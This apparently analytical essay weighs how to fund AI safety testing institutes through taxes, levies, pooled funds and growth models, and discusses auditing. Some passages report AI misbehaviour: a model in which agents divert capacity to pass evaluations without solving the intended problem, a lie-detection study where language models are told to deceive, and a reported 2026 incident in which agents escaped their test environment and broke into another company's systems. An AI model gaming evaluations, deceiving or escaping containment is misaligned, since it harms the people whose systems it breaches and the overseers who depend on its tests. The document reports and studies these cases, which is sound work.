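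Safety testing would have to compete with other causes for revenue from the same tax base. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a US bill that would spend the proceeds on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Testing needs far less money than these programmes, so lawmakers could easily add it to a larger tax or leave it out.

Faivre and Cen discuss lowering the tax for companies whose systems do well on safety benchmarks, a refinement that would be particularly unsuitable here. They warn that companies might pass the benchmarks while doing little to reduce the underlying risk. If the tax also funded the benchmarks, each increase in the rate would give developers a stronger reason to train on the test questions, and the institute would have to spend more on replacing them.

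### Token taxes

Irwin and colleagues favour a token tax because it is charged where AI is used instead of where its developer is located. A country with no AI companies of its own could still collect money when its residents use foreign models, so many countries could contribute to shared tests.

Collecting the tax depends on an accurate count of the tokens a model generates. The developer knows this number, but the customer sees only the answer. Irwin and colleagues therefore want the cloud company that runs the model to check the developer's count from outside. If the check fails, the cloud company applies a standard rate based on average use, and if that fails too, it inspects the model's internal operation. It then tells the government how much tax is due. But Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest shareholders, so they would be checking the tax bill of a company they partly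 own.

Britain has considered the tax as a way to replace revenue from lost jobs. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a London think tank, admits that a country acting alone would raise costs for its own businesses and would have to ask foreign developers to submit to continuous audits (The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026)). That would be a lot of administration for a budget of $84 million. Testing alone would not justify a token tax, but a government that sets one up for larger purposes can give a small part of the money to testing.

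Token taxes also do not apply to the training of new models, as Faivre and Cen observe. A company could spend billions training a dangerous system and owe nothing until it started selling the system's output.

### Taxes on computing power

A tax on computing power covers training as well as use. It could also change how much effort developers put into safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. If Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts it uses for each, then

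p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises.

When the developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. At a higher price, developers buy less computing power for safety work, which increases the danger, but they also build weaker systems, which are easier to make safe when θ is positive.

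Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and the developer starts with a 90% chance of safety and halves both purchases. If θ is 1.5, the odds of safety rise from 9 to about 10.7, and the chance rises to 91.5%. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall to about 7.6, and the chance falls to 88.3%. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, and Jensen and colleagues say there is much less research on how computing power improves safety than on how it improves performance.

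The effect hardly matters for a small levy. With the same numbers, a tax that makes developers buy 0.1% less computing power changes the odds by about 0.025%. The result is a reason to be cautious about taxes of 10% or more, which governments might impose for other purposes.

Exemptions could matter more, because exempting one developer from a heavy tax is like subsidizing it. Jensen and colleagues find that a very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make the race more dangerous, so a government that exempts its national champion might increase the risk. Exempting auditors makes more sense, because otherwise the tax would raise the price of the computing power it is supposed to help them buy.

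### Charges on AI capacity

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines a charge on the computing capacity that companies give to AI agents. In the model, agents divert some of this capacity to things their owners do not want, such as passing an evaluation without solving the intended problem. Diverting more capacity raises the risk of a loss that hits every company. Each company ignores its own effect on that risk when deciding how much capacity to install.

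If the economy has only one sector, companies may install too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut makes people better off. That can change with two sectors. In Pinter's example, more AI capacity in a sector that produces consumer devices makes software scarcer. The price of software rises, which gives software agents more reason to do useful work. A charge on one sector raises welfare and a charge on the other lowers it. A government would need to know a great deal about the economy to choose the right sector to charge.

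Pinter also considers verification, which is spending by owners that reduces their agents' incentive to divert capacity. More verification alone does not necessarily help, because when all companies verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. But a small shift of money from capacity to verification can make people better off. This gives some support to a capacity charge that pays for testing, although owners in the model verify their own agents rather than sharing an institute. The model is also highly stylised, and Pinter asked AI systems for plausible parameter values.

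### A pooled fund

The fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would not need a tax law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could bring the first members together and provide the initial money, and philanthropists could add to it. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid competition-law problems when rival companies pool their money. The fund would also decide who qualifies as an assessor.

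A voluntary industry fund could start sooner than a tax, and the companies would have more influence over it than over a government agency. That influence is also a weakness, because even companies that cannot choose their own assessors can threaten to leave. A developer that left would save its contribution and could still use any tests the fund had published. In a crash, several might stop paying at once. OpenAI's experience with its computing pledge suggests that a voluntary percentage is hard to enforce once announced. A law could make contributions compulsory, but they would then be a levy collected by the fund instead of the government.

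### Fees and set-asides in other fields

The United States funds audit oversight by setting a total first and then dividing it among listed companies. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to oversee those companies' auditors. Under section 109, the board draws up a budget, which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, must approve. The companies share the cost in proportion to their average market value over the previous 12 months. If every company's value halves, each still pays the same amount, so the board keeps its full budget.

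An AI institute with an $84 million budget could divide its costs among companies by revenue in the same way. At their third-quarter revenue pace, Anthropic would pay about $53 million and OpenAI about $31 million. Together, they would pay 0.08% of their revenue at that pace, or 0.48% of their 2025 revenue. The institute would have a stable budget, but the companies would lose the certainty of a fixed rate. The method would also be less secure than it is for the audit board, because thousands of listed companies share the board's costs. If either Anthropic or OpenAI failed, the other would owe the full $84 million.

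The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates the largest online platforms and search engines, also bases its fee on costs. Article 43 allows the European Commission to charge these companies an annual fee that covers its estimated spending on supervising them. The fee depends partly on how many users each service has in the EU, but it cannot exceed 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income in the previous year. A company without profits therefore pays nothing, so an AI levy with the same cap would collect nothing from OpenAI and Anthropic for as long as they made losses.

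Meta complained that profitable companies had to pay more because unprofitable ones paid nothing. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to set its method for counting users. An AI levy would need its definitions in the law from the start, since deciding how much of a company's revenue comes from AI sounds harder than counting users.

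Faivre and Cen cite the fees that tobacco companies pay towards their regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. The 2009 law behind the fees listed the products they applied to, including cigarettes, cigars and snuff, but not e-cigarettes. When smokers switched to vaping, the agency had to supervise a new industry whose products brought in no fees. A levy charged on chatbots or tokens could likewise miss the next way of selling AI.

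The Human Genome Project is the clearest example of a true fixed share. In 1993, Congress required the federal genome centre to spend at least 5% of its research money on the ethical and legal questions the research raised. The share was measured on a public budget, which no company could hide or relocate. The law let the centre's director spend less on ethics after certifying to Congress that too few proposals were good enough. A safety fund might need a similar exception, because few people can write hard tests.

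Five percent of federal spending on non-defence AI research would be $165 million a year, about twice the cost of a fully equipped CAISI. A share of that budget would be easy to calculate and probably survive a stock-market crash. But it would not have grown with AI companies' sales in 2026 unless Congress had also increased AI research spending.

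## Should the share rise or fall as the AI sector grows?

A country's tests, audit tools and secure facilities form a stock. Spending adds to this stock, which shrinks as tests become outdated and equipment ages. A simple calculation, using invented values for illustration, gives the share of AI sector output that would keep the stock in proportion to the industry.

Let S be the value of the stock and Y the AI sector's output, and suppose S has to stay at a fraction k of Y. Output grows at a rate g, and the stock wears out at a rate d. Each year's spending then has to replace what has worn out, dS, and enlarge the stock to match the industry, gS. Since S = kY, dividing the total by Y gives

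share = k(g + d)

If an industry has output of $100 billion and k is 0.1%, the stock should be worth $100 million. With a d of 0.5, the stock loses about 39% of its value in a year. If output triples each year, g is about 1.1, and the country has to spend $50 million on replacement and $110 million on expansion. If g is 0.2, which means growth of about 22% a year, expansion costs $20 million.

| Growth of output | Share needed to keep the stock at 0.1% of output | Stock that a fixed 0.1% share would sustain |
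|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | 0.16% | 0.06% of output |
| 22% a year | 0.07% | 0.14% of output |
| None | 0.05% | 0.20% of output |

A constant share is therefore right only while growth, wear and the required ratio stay constant. In this calculation, the share should be high during a boom and fall when growth slows, even if the industry never shrinks. A country that fixed the share at 0.1% would have too little infrastructure while the industry was tripling and more than it needed afterwards.

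Wear probably depends on growth too. If sales triple because models have improved, tests go out of date sooner, for the reasons Esposito and Zhang give. If d is 1 during the boom, the required share is 0.21% instead of 0.16%. But if sales triple because more people use the same models, the old tests still work.

The weakest assumption is that k stays constant. If k grows at a rate h, the share becomes k(g + d + h). k could fall as the industry grows, because sales can triple without tripling the number of frontier models, and one evaluation suite can serve the whole industry. If the country needs the same $100 million stock however much the industry sells, it spends $50 million every year, and the share falls by two-thirds each time output triples. But k could also rise, because more capable systems need longer and harder tests. If k grows at a rate of 0.3 while output grows at 0.2, the share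 is 0.1%, higher than the 0.07% required if k stayed constant. We can't tell from this calculation which effect is larger, and nobody has measured k.

### Richer societies and the value of survival

Economists have a separate argument for a rising share, which concerns what people want as they become richer. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, begins with a model he calls Russian roulette. In each period, society decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fraction ḡ, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills everyone in the model. Research is worth the risk as long as, approximately,

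ḡ > π/(1 − π) × u(c)/(u′(c)c)

The last term is the value of a period of life divided by a period's consumption. It depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is below 1, the ratio can stay constant, and society may go on taking the same gamble forever. When γ is above 1, satisfaction has an upper limit and the ratio rises with consumption, because people who already have plenty gain little from having more but have more to lose by dying.

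If γ is 2 and a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption today, a society would accept a risk of about 0.4% in exchange for a 2% increase in consumption. If consumption doubled, a year of life would be worth ten years of consumption, and the acceptable risk would fall to 0.2%. At ten times today's consumption, it would be about 0.04%.

Jones then builds a fuller model in which research can save lives and no longer causes disasters. Society chooses how many people should be scientists, and divides them between ideas for consumption goods and ideas for life-saving goods, such as drugs and airbags. It also divides its workers between making the two kinds of goods. As a benchmark, Jones first holds all three choices fixed. Consumption and life-saving then grow at the same speed, and the death rate falls towards zero.

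That rule of thumb is a poor guide to the best policy. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, society should keep moving scientists and workers into work that saves lives. Consumption would still grow, but perhaps at 1% a year instead of the 4% that was possible.

Some data fit this prediction. Jones wrote in the NBER Reporter (2013) that health spending had risen as a share of GDP in every OECD country with data for the period he examined. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, adds that health takes a growing share of research spending, and that American companies pay much more to comply with health, safety and environmental rules than they did in 1970. Clancy calls this evidence correlational. Ageing populations could explain some of it. Health care also mainly benefits the person who receives it, so people have reason to buy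 more as they get richer, whereas a richer taxpayer who wants safer AI can leave others to pay for it.

### When the economy creates the danger

In Jones's fuller model, consumption does not make anyone less safe. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, changes this and applies the model to disasters that could end civilisation. The risk per year is

risk = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

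C is the whole economy's consumption and H is its output of safety goods, which range from pollution control to stronger locks on nuclear weapons. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and how strongly safety goods lower it.

Under this formula, if a country always devotes the same fractions of its workers and scientists to safety, consumption (C) and safety output (H) eventually grow at the same rate, and each doubling of both multiplies the risk by 2^(ε−β). The risk then stays constant only if ε and β are equal. If ε is 1 and β is 0.8, each doubling raises the risk by about 15%. To prevent that increase, the country has to multiply safety output by 2.4 when consumption doubles.

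Aschenbrenner then asks what an impatient and selfish society would choose. When β is at least as large as ε, the fractions of workers and scientists devoted to safety rise towards 100% if

γ > 1 + (β − ε) × ((1 − φ)/(αλ) + 1)

Here α measures how much new ideas add to production, λ how much extra scientists add to the flow of ideas, and φ how far past ideas make new ones easier to find. If α and λ are 1, φ is 0 and β exceeds ε by 0.4, the threshold for γ is 1.8. A society with a γ of 2 moves ever more people into safety. With a γ of 1.5, the fractions devoted to safety fall towards zero, because the risk is declining anyway as the economy grows and people would rather consume more. The theory can therefore support a rising or a falling share, depending on numbers that economists can estimate only roughly.

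The working paper *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) finds that risk first rises and then falls under moderate assumptions. At first, people are rich enough to build dangerous technologies but not rich enough to want to spend much on controlling them. The 2019 draft also warns that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows very quickly with the size of the economy and research soon yields less.

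Critics question the link between wealth and safety. In the online discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter named Carl argued that dangerous spending can come from rivalry rather than a lack of wealth. Rich countries in an arms race may keep building weapons that each would prefer not to need. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, he objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger. He considers new technology a more plausible cause of the worst risks, since consuming less would not necessarily make people safer from an engineered virus, for example.

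Both models also concern shares of the whole economy, so they have little direct bearing on the share of AI sector output. Suppose a country raises spending on AI safety infrastructure from 0.001% to 0.01% of GDP as it gets richer, while the AI sector grows from 1% to 20% of GDP. Spending then rises tenfold relative to GDP but falls from 0.1% to 0.05% of AI sector output.

The wealth effect is slow as well. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year and γ is 2, the value of life relative to consumption rises by about a quarter in ten years, which would justify an equal percentage rise in the budget relative to consumption if nothing else changed. An AI sector that grows by 22% a year becomes about seven times as large in the same decade. Unless AI makes people rich very quickly, the wealth effect is too weak to determine a budget rule for the next few years.

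### Could faster growth make the world safer?

Aschenbrenner later revised the model with the economist Philip Trammell. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) drops the division of scientists between two sectors and makes technology itself the source of danger, which deals with part of Thorstad's objection. In this model, technology improves at a steady rate, and at each level society faces some yearly risk of catastrophe, called state risk. The total risk depends on how dangerous each level is and how long society stays there. If society spends 20 years at a level with a risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk from that level is about 2%. Spending only ten years there halves it.

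Moving faster helps only if later stages are safer, since otherwise catastrophe comes eventually at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that policy could make them safer. In their model, technology A sets the most that people could consume. A planner lets them consume a fraction x and gives up the rest for safety, and the yearly risk is

risk = constant × A^α × x^β

where β is greater than both α and 1. At first the planner gives up nothing, because people are poor and extra consumption is still worth a lot. After a certain date x starts to fall. With the values used in the paper's simulation (α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5 and technology growth of 2% a year), x eventually falls by about 1.2% a year. Consumption still grows by 0.8% a year, and the risk declines by 0.4% a year.

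Faster growth then lowers total risk in two ways. Society spends less time at each dangerous level, and the prospect of a richer future gives the planner more reason to protect it now. The effect is modest in the paper's example, where jumping ten years ahead along the same path would raise the chance of long-run survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

The model's initial period without safety spending is a poor argument for waiting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard it as a potentially unappealing feature of the simple model, one that arises because the first bit of safety spending has only a limited effect. If the first dollar were effective enough, the planner would start spending immediately, even while the risk was still rising. The simulation's timetable is also of little help to a government setting a budget for 2027, because it covers centuries. Its first year can be read as 1949, and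 risk does not begin to fall until about a hundred years later.

A second kind of risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, comes from introducing a new technology. Speed doesn't affect the total risk if each experiment is equally dangerous at any pace, but it does if hurried experiments are more dangerous. Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year with one experiment a year and 0.4% a year with two. Ten experiments then carry a total risk of about 1% at the slower pace and 2% at the faster one. A revised version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, make clear that this rate can still be finite.

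These results concern balanced progress, in which safety tools advance along with everything else. The 2024 draft gives a counterexample in which safety tools improve on their own timetable. They reduce risk in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², while technology raises it in proportion to (1 + t) to some power. If the power is 0.5, total risk is finite and civilisation has some chance of surviving. If faster development raises the power to 1.5, that chance drops to zero. An AI industry that triples while its testers take years to write new tests is closer to this case than to balanced growth. The argument for speed therefore depends on safety spending keeping up, and it gives no reason to cut the budget during a boom.

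The fraction given up in this model also includes bans on dangerous products and income lost through regulation. A government can ban a product in a day but needs much longer to build a testing institute, and the model does not include hiring delays.

### When should a funder spend?

The models above cover whole economies over long periods. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a narrower decision, closer to an institute's. A group of philanthropists wants to raise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of what people can do, turns out well. The group must decide how much of its money to spend each year and how much to save.

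The model follows three stocks. Money earns interest until the funder spends it. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers. Influence is the funder's degree of control over how developers build AGI, whether through personal contacts or through policy. For research R and yearly research spending x,

change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03R

The exponent of 0.3 means doubling one year's spending adds only 23% more research that year. The second term means research loses about 3% of its value each year. Influence responds even less to extra spending, with an exponent of 0.2, and half of it disappears in under three years. Influence also gets more expensive as other people compete for it, and eventually costs 50 times as much as in 2015.

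Research and influence together make up preparedness. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparedness helps little at first, a lot in the middle and little again near the top. The program searches for the spending schedule with the highest overall chance of success, given the funder's beliefs about when AGI will arrive. The table gives the recommended average spending for 2022–2030 as a percentage of the funder's capital. The difficulty levels correspond to a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

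| Difficulty of success | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year and concluded that most should spend faster. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the recommended schedule improves the result by 39% in the medium case for 2030 but by less than 2% in the hard case for 2050. (They give more than one figure for two of the hard cases.) The timing of spending therefore matters most when AGI is near, and hardly at all in some of the other cases.

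The expected date has moved earlier since then. In October 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, gave 2040 as the median date for AGI. In July 2026, the site's list of questions showed October 2032 for the first general AI system. The 2030 column assumes about eight years' notice, so it now fits the newer forecast better than the other columns do.

Funders should spend faster if they discount the future more, or if large yearly budgets are less wasteful than the model assumes. With ten times as much money, they should spend a much larger percentage each year because they can reach the steep part of the S-curve quickly. With a tenth as much, they should save first. If funders can spend a tenth of their money in the six months after a "fire alarm" (clear evidence that AGI is about to arrive), the result improves by 36%, and they should also spend more before the alarm.

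The model's roughly 40 adjustable parameters are guesses, and Cook spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". When he drew nearly all of them at random from ranges in a later addition, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. This still favours early spending, though at a rate far below the 35% in the table.

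The funding was also uncertain. Cook and Corlouer attributed $32.3 billion to the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, and $17 billion of that was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. His company FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. In the original model, savings grew by 20% a year at first, and such a loss could not be represented. The version with random inputs can represent one.

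Little of the schedule applies to governments. A philanthropist who spends nothing this year has more next year, whereas an agency usually has to return unspent money, and a government can raise taxes again whenever it needs to. The percentages are also shares of a funder's savings, so the 35% is not a rate for a levy on AI revenue. Governments can still use the model's reasoning about timing. Money is more useful before a critical period than after it, some purchases last much longer than others, and several moderate budgets usually achieve more than one enormous one.

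A second model in the same work separates assets that grow, such as skills, people and trust, from direct work, which loses value at a rate of 0.5 a year, the same rate as infrastructure in the stock calculation. If AGI is likely around 2040 or 2050, philanthropists should spend no more than about 3% of their capacity a year on direct work for now and save most of the effort for when AGI is close. If AGI is likely around 2030, the figure is 5–10%. By the same logic, an institute should train staff early and write most of its tests shortly before it needs them. But the logic is weaker for an institute, because it has to test the AI models that developers release every year, while the philanthropists are preparing for a single event.

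### How quickly can an institute use the money?

A sudden increase in funding would not immediately produce good tests, which is a practical difficulty for every argument in favor of one. Cook and Corlouer say that funders of AI safety lacked the capacity to vet proposals and had too few projects that could grow. They assume that the returns to spending are constant over time, and list this as a limitation because funders can start small projects that will be able to use more money later.

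Under their exponent of 0.3, spending money faster could produce much less research. If $100 million produces one unit of research in a year, $300 million produces only about 1.4 units. Spread evenly over three years, the same $300 million produces slightly less than three units, because earlier work depreciates. The exponent is a guess about research funding and may not fit test writing, but a shortage of experts causes diminishing returns there too.

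Hiring limits how fast an institute can grow. At $350,000 a person, CAISI's $10 million appropriation would pay for about 29 people. The fully equipped version would have about 185. If an institute can increase its staff by 50% a year without a serious loss of quality, growing from 29 people to 185 would take between four and five years. The 50% rate is an assumption, since none of these works measures how fast a government can hire AI specialists.

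The next table combines this limit with the stock calculation. AI sector output starts at $100 billion, triples twice, and then grows by 22% a year.

| Year | AI sector output | Budget from the stock calculation | Largest budget the institute can use | That budget as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $160 million | $10 million | 0.010% |
| 3 | $900 billion | $630 million | $23 million | 0.003% |
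| 5 | $1.3 trillion | $940 million | $51 million | 0.004% |
| 7 | $2.0 trillion | $1.4 billion | $114 million | 0.006% |

The amounts in the third column are unreliable because they depend on the invented k. The direction of change in the last column is more informative. The stock calculation gives a high share during the boom and a lower one afterwards, but the share that the institute can use falls during the boom and rises when growth slows. A government that followed the calculation would give the institute far more than it could spend well in the first years, and might then cut the share just when the institute had trained enough people.

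Contracts with universities and private testing companies would ease the hiring limit, at least until they competed for the same few specialists. Buying processors would also help, because it does not depend on recruitment. Higher salaries attract people faster, but some of them would come from other auditors, which adds little to total testing. The hiring limit is therefore a reason to start early and grow steadily. It also weakens the arguments for waiting until society is richer or AGI is clearly close, because an institute that has not already trained its staff cannot use a large emergency budget.

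Early growth in funding should not go into a large early collection of tests, because tests lose value quickly. With a d of 0.5, a suite retains 61% of its value after one year and 22% after three, so a $10 million suite written three years before anyone needs it would be worth about $2.2 million by then. Cook and Corlouer assume that research loses only 3% a year, so $10 million of research would still be worth about $9.1 million after three years.

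Better knowledge is another reason to delay, since testers may learn which dangers matter and which methods work. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that later safety research may be more productive but that waiting leaves people unprotected from earlier hazards. Suppose a suite costs $2.3 million and has an even chance of covering a danger that turns out to be important. After a year of wear, its expected value is only about $0.7 million. Writing it now makes sense if this year's results are worth the other $1.6 million. They may well be if a model due for release this year could be dangerous, because a better test next year cannot prevent harm already done. If no current system could plausibly pose the danger, the institute does better to wait, and can have its staff study the danger before writing the test.

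## How should the money be divided among tests, computing power and auditors?

An extra $1 million a year would pay for about 44 hard tasks at $23,000 each, 3,300 attempts at such tasks at $300 each, or nearly three more employees at a testing institute. The best choice depends on what currently limits the institute's audits. More computing power won't help if it has nobody to read the transcripts, and a new task is useless if the developer won't let anyone run it.

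Statisticians have a standard formula for choosing between tasks and processor time. A model's score is uncertain partly because the suite contains only some of the tasks it could have contained, and partly because results vary from one attempt to the next. Writing more tasks reduces both kinds of error, while repeating attempts reduces only the second. If the two kinds of variation are equally large, the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy is for each model to attempt each task this many times:

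√(w/(M × c))

Here w is the cost of writing a task, c is the cost of one attempt and M is the number of models that will take the test. If a task costs $23,000 to write and an attempt costs $300, a suite for one model should use about nine attempts per task, and computing takes about a tenth of the money. A suite for 20 models should use only two attempts per model on each task, but computing takes a third of the money because every task has to run on all 20.

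The formula assumes that the auditor needs only the model's answers, but some audits also require seeing part of the model's internal workings.

### Can data and computing replace access?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far an auditor can make up for limited access with other resources. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to detect something, such as a lie, from what an auditor would be allowed to see. They varied the access, the number of queries and the size of the probe, and recorded how well the probe did with each combination.

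A curve can connect the combinations of access and data that produce equally good audits. If it includes both little access with a lot of data and more access with less data, the auditor can use more of one to make up for less of the other. If the curve runs parallel to the data axis, more data does not improve the audit.

The lowest level of access covers only the model's final answer. The next level adds the numbers behind it, such as the probability the model gave to each word. Further levels add access to hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the calculation), starting with the one nearest the output.

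"Compute" in this research means the number of adjustable values in the probe, which ranges from 500 to 200,000. The largest model that Goyal and colleagues audited has 72 billion such values. Their results therefore indicate when a more elaborate analysis helps, but they can't be used to set a budget for processor time, because most of that time goes on running the audited model.

| Audit task | Gain from access | Gain from data | Gain from a larger probe |
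|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating unfairness (fall in average error) | 0.01–0.03 | 0.04–0.10, except with small probes | 0.02–0.10 |
| Detecting manipulated answers (rise in AUROC) | About 0.19 | Little beyond 100 queries per model | Little beyond the smallest probes |
| Detecting lies (rise in AUROC) | 0.13 from one hidden layer | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 with the most data |

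AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen lie or manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

The fairness audit estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different amounts of bias and let the probe see between 4 and 100 queries and responses. Access helped little, because the difference depends only on the classifier's outputs. An auditor could also subtract one average from the other without training a probe, so the benefit of a larger probe may have more to do with the method than with fairness audits in general.

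In the manipulation audit, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The substitute had a different prediction but similar confidence, which made it hard to spot. Across 1,500 small classifiers, a probe given only the predictions did no better than guessing, however much data it had. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains information about the real input that later layers lose.

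In the lie-detection audit, four large language models judged whether statements were true, after being told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. Without access to hidden layers, 3,000 transcripts gave an average AUROC of 0.90. With one hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. Deeper layers added 0.01 or less each. An auditor negotiating with a reluctant developer could therefore give up access to most of the model's internals but insist on one hidden layer.

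That trade-off would not work for every model. On Mistral's model, deeper layers kept helping, and more data could make up for missing hidden layers. The AUROC from the text alone was 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. So a rule based on one model could give the auditor too little access to another.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to chance on two models. When the probe could see hidden layers, more training data made results on unseen kinds of lies slightly worse on average. A buyer should therefore be wary of paying for thousands more examples of one kind of lie. Examples of several kinds might be a better purchase, but Goyal and colleagues did not train a probe on a mixture.

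Their contour plots are also somewhat optimistic, because each point is the best of 64 runs on the test data. A real auditor would not know which replies are lies, and so could not pick out the best run. The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny classifiers with five inputs, so they may not apply to frontier models.

### When access runs out before money

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, the non-profit evaluator METR published a report based on what Goyal and colleagues describe as the only external investigation of the incident. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

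At $350,000 per employee per year, 18 days of work cost about $27,000. Ten times that amount would have paid for 30 researchers, but they still could not have queried the model, and more processors would not have helped.

A legal right of access could have made more difference, and it would have cost taxpayers little. The breach did not trigger California's reporting law, SB 53, which covers only "critical safety incidents" and defines them in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A government that plans to pay for deep audits should decide what auditors may see before it buys the equipment to analyse it.

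### Public institute or private auditors?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. It found that public bodies do more of the auditing when the information is sensitive, claims are expensive to check, the risks are poorly understood, and an accident could badly harm outsiders. In aviation, public bodies help to design audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

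When these conditions are weaker, Stein and colleagues would give the work to whoever already has the staff, expertise and access, or can acquire them most easily. For advanced AI, they want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that examine a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision would audit management and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers. Stein and colleagues recommend funding both with a mix of public money and industry fees. They think the public body might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU, roughly in line with the 185 or so at a fully equipped CAISI.

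The results from Goyal and colleagues fit this division fairly well. A private auditor can measure unfairness from answers alone, but must look inside the model to check whether the developer has substituted its answers. The case studies are weaker evidence about whether the division would work, because they record who performs audits in each industry without measuring how good the audits are. An arrangement may survive because of history or lobbying. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that their staffing estimates are rough.

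Brundage and colleagues would rely more on private auditors, even for confidential material. The disagreement depends largely on whether secure rooms, strict contracts and software can protect a developer's secrets from a private firm. If they can, one of the main reasons for using a public body becomes weaker. Otherwise, developers may refuse to admit the private firms that a government pays to do deep audits.

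### Paying for more assurance

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe one system. At the highest level, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company.

The first level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to soon reach the second level, where auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. Nobody can yet audit at the third or fourth level, because neither the technology nor the organisations are ready.

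A government therefore can't buy the highest level of assurance today at any price. It can pay for research and trial audits that might make the upper levels possible. Brundage and colleagues recommend that philanthropists and AI companies also fund this work, but don't estimate what an audit costs at each level. Better assurance may also require a wider range of experts, since a company-wide audit needs people who know security and management as well as machine learning.

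They also want a non-profit body that would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve the body's standards. Funding it would leave less money for tests, but without it the government might pay for many audits and not know which ones to trust.

### How should private auditors be paid?

A government that pays private auditors has to give them a reason to do careful work. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) compares payment schemes when the government cannot tell good auditors from poor ones. In the model, a good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a poor auditor never does, but the good auditor earns one unit less. AI companies see how good their auditor is before deciding whether to take precautions.

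The table shows what each auditor earns when companies behave safely only under a good auditor. The public payment is 1.2 units, as in the paper's main simulations.

| Payment scheme | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---|---|
| No public payment | −1 | 0 |
| Same payment to every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Payment withdrawn if the auditor misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

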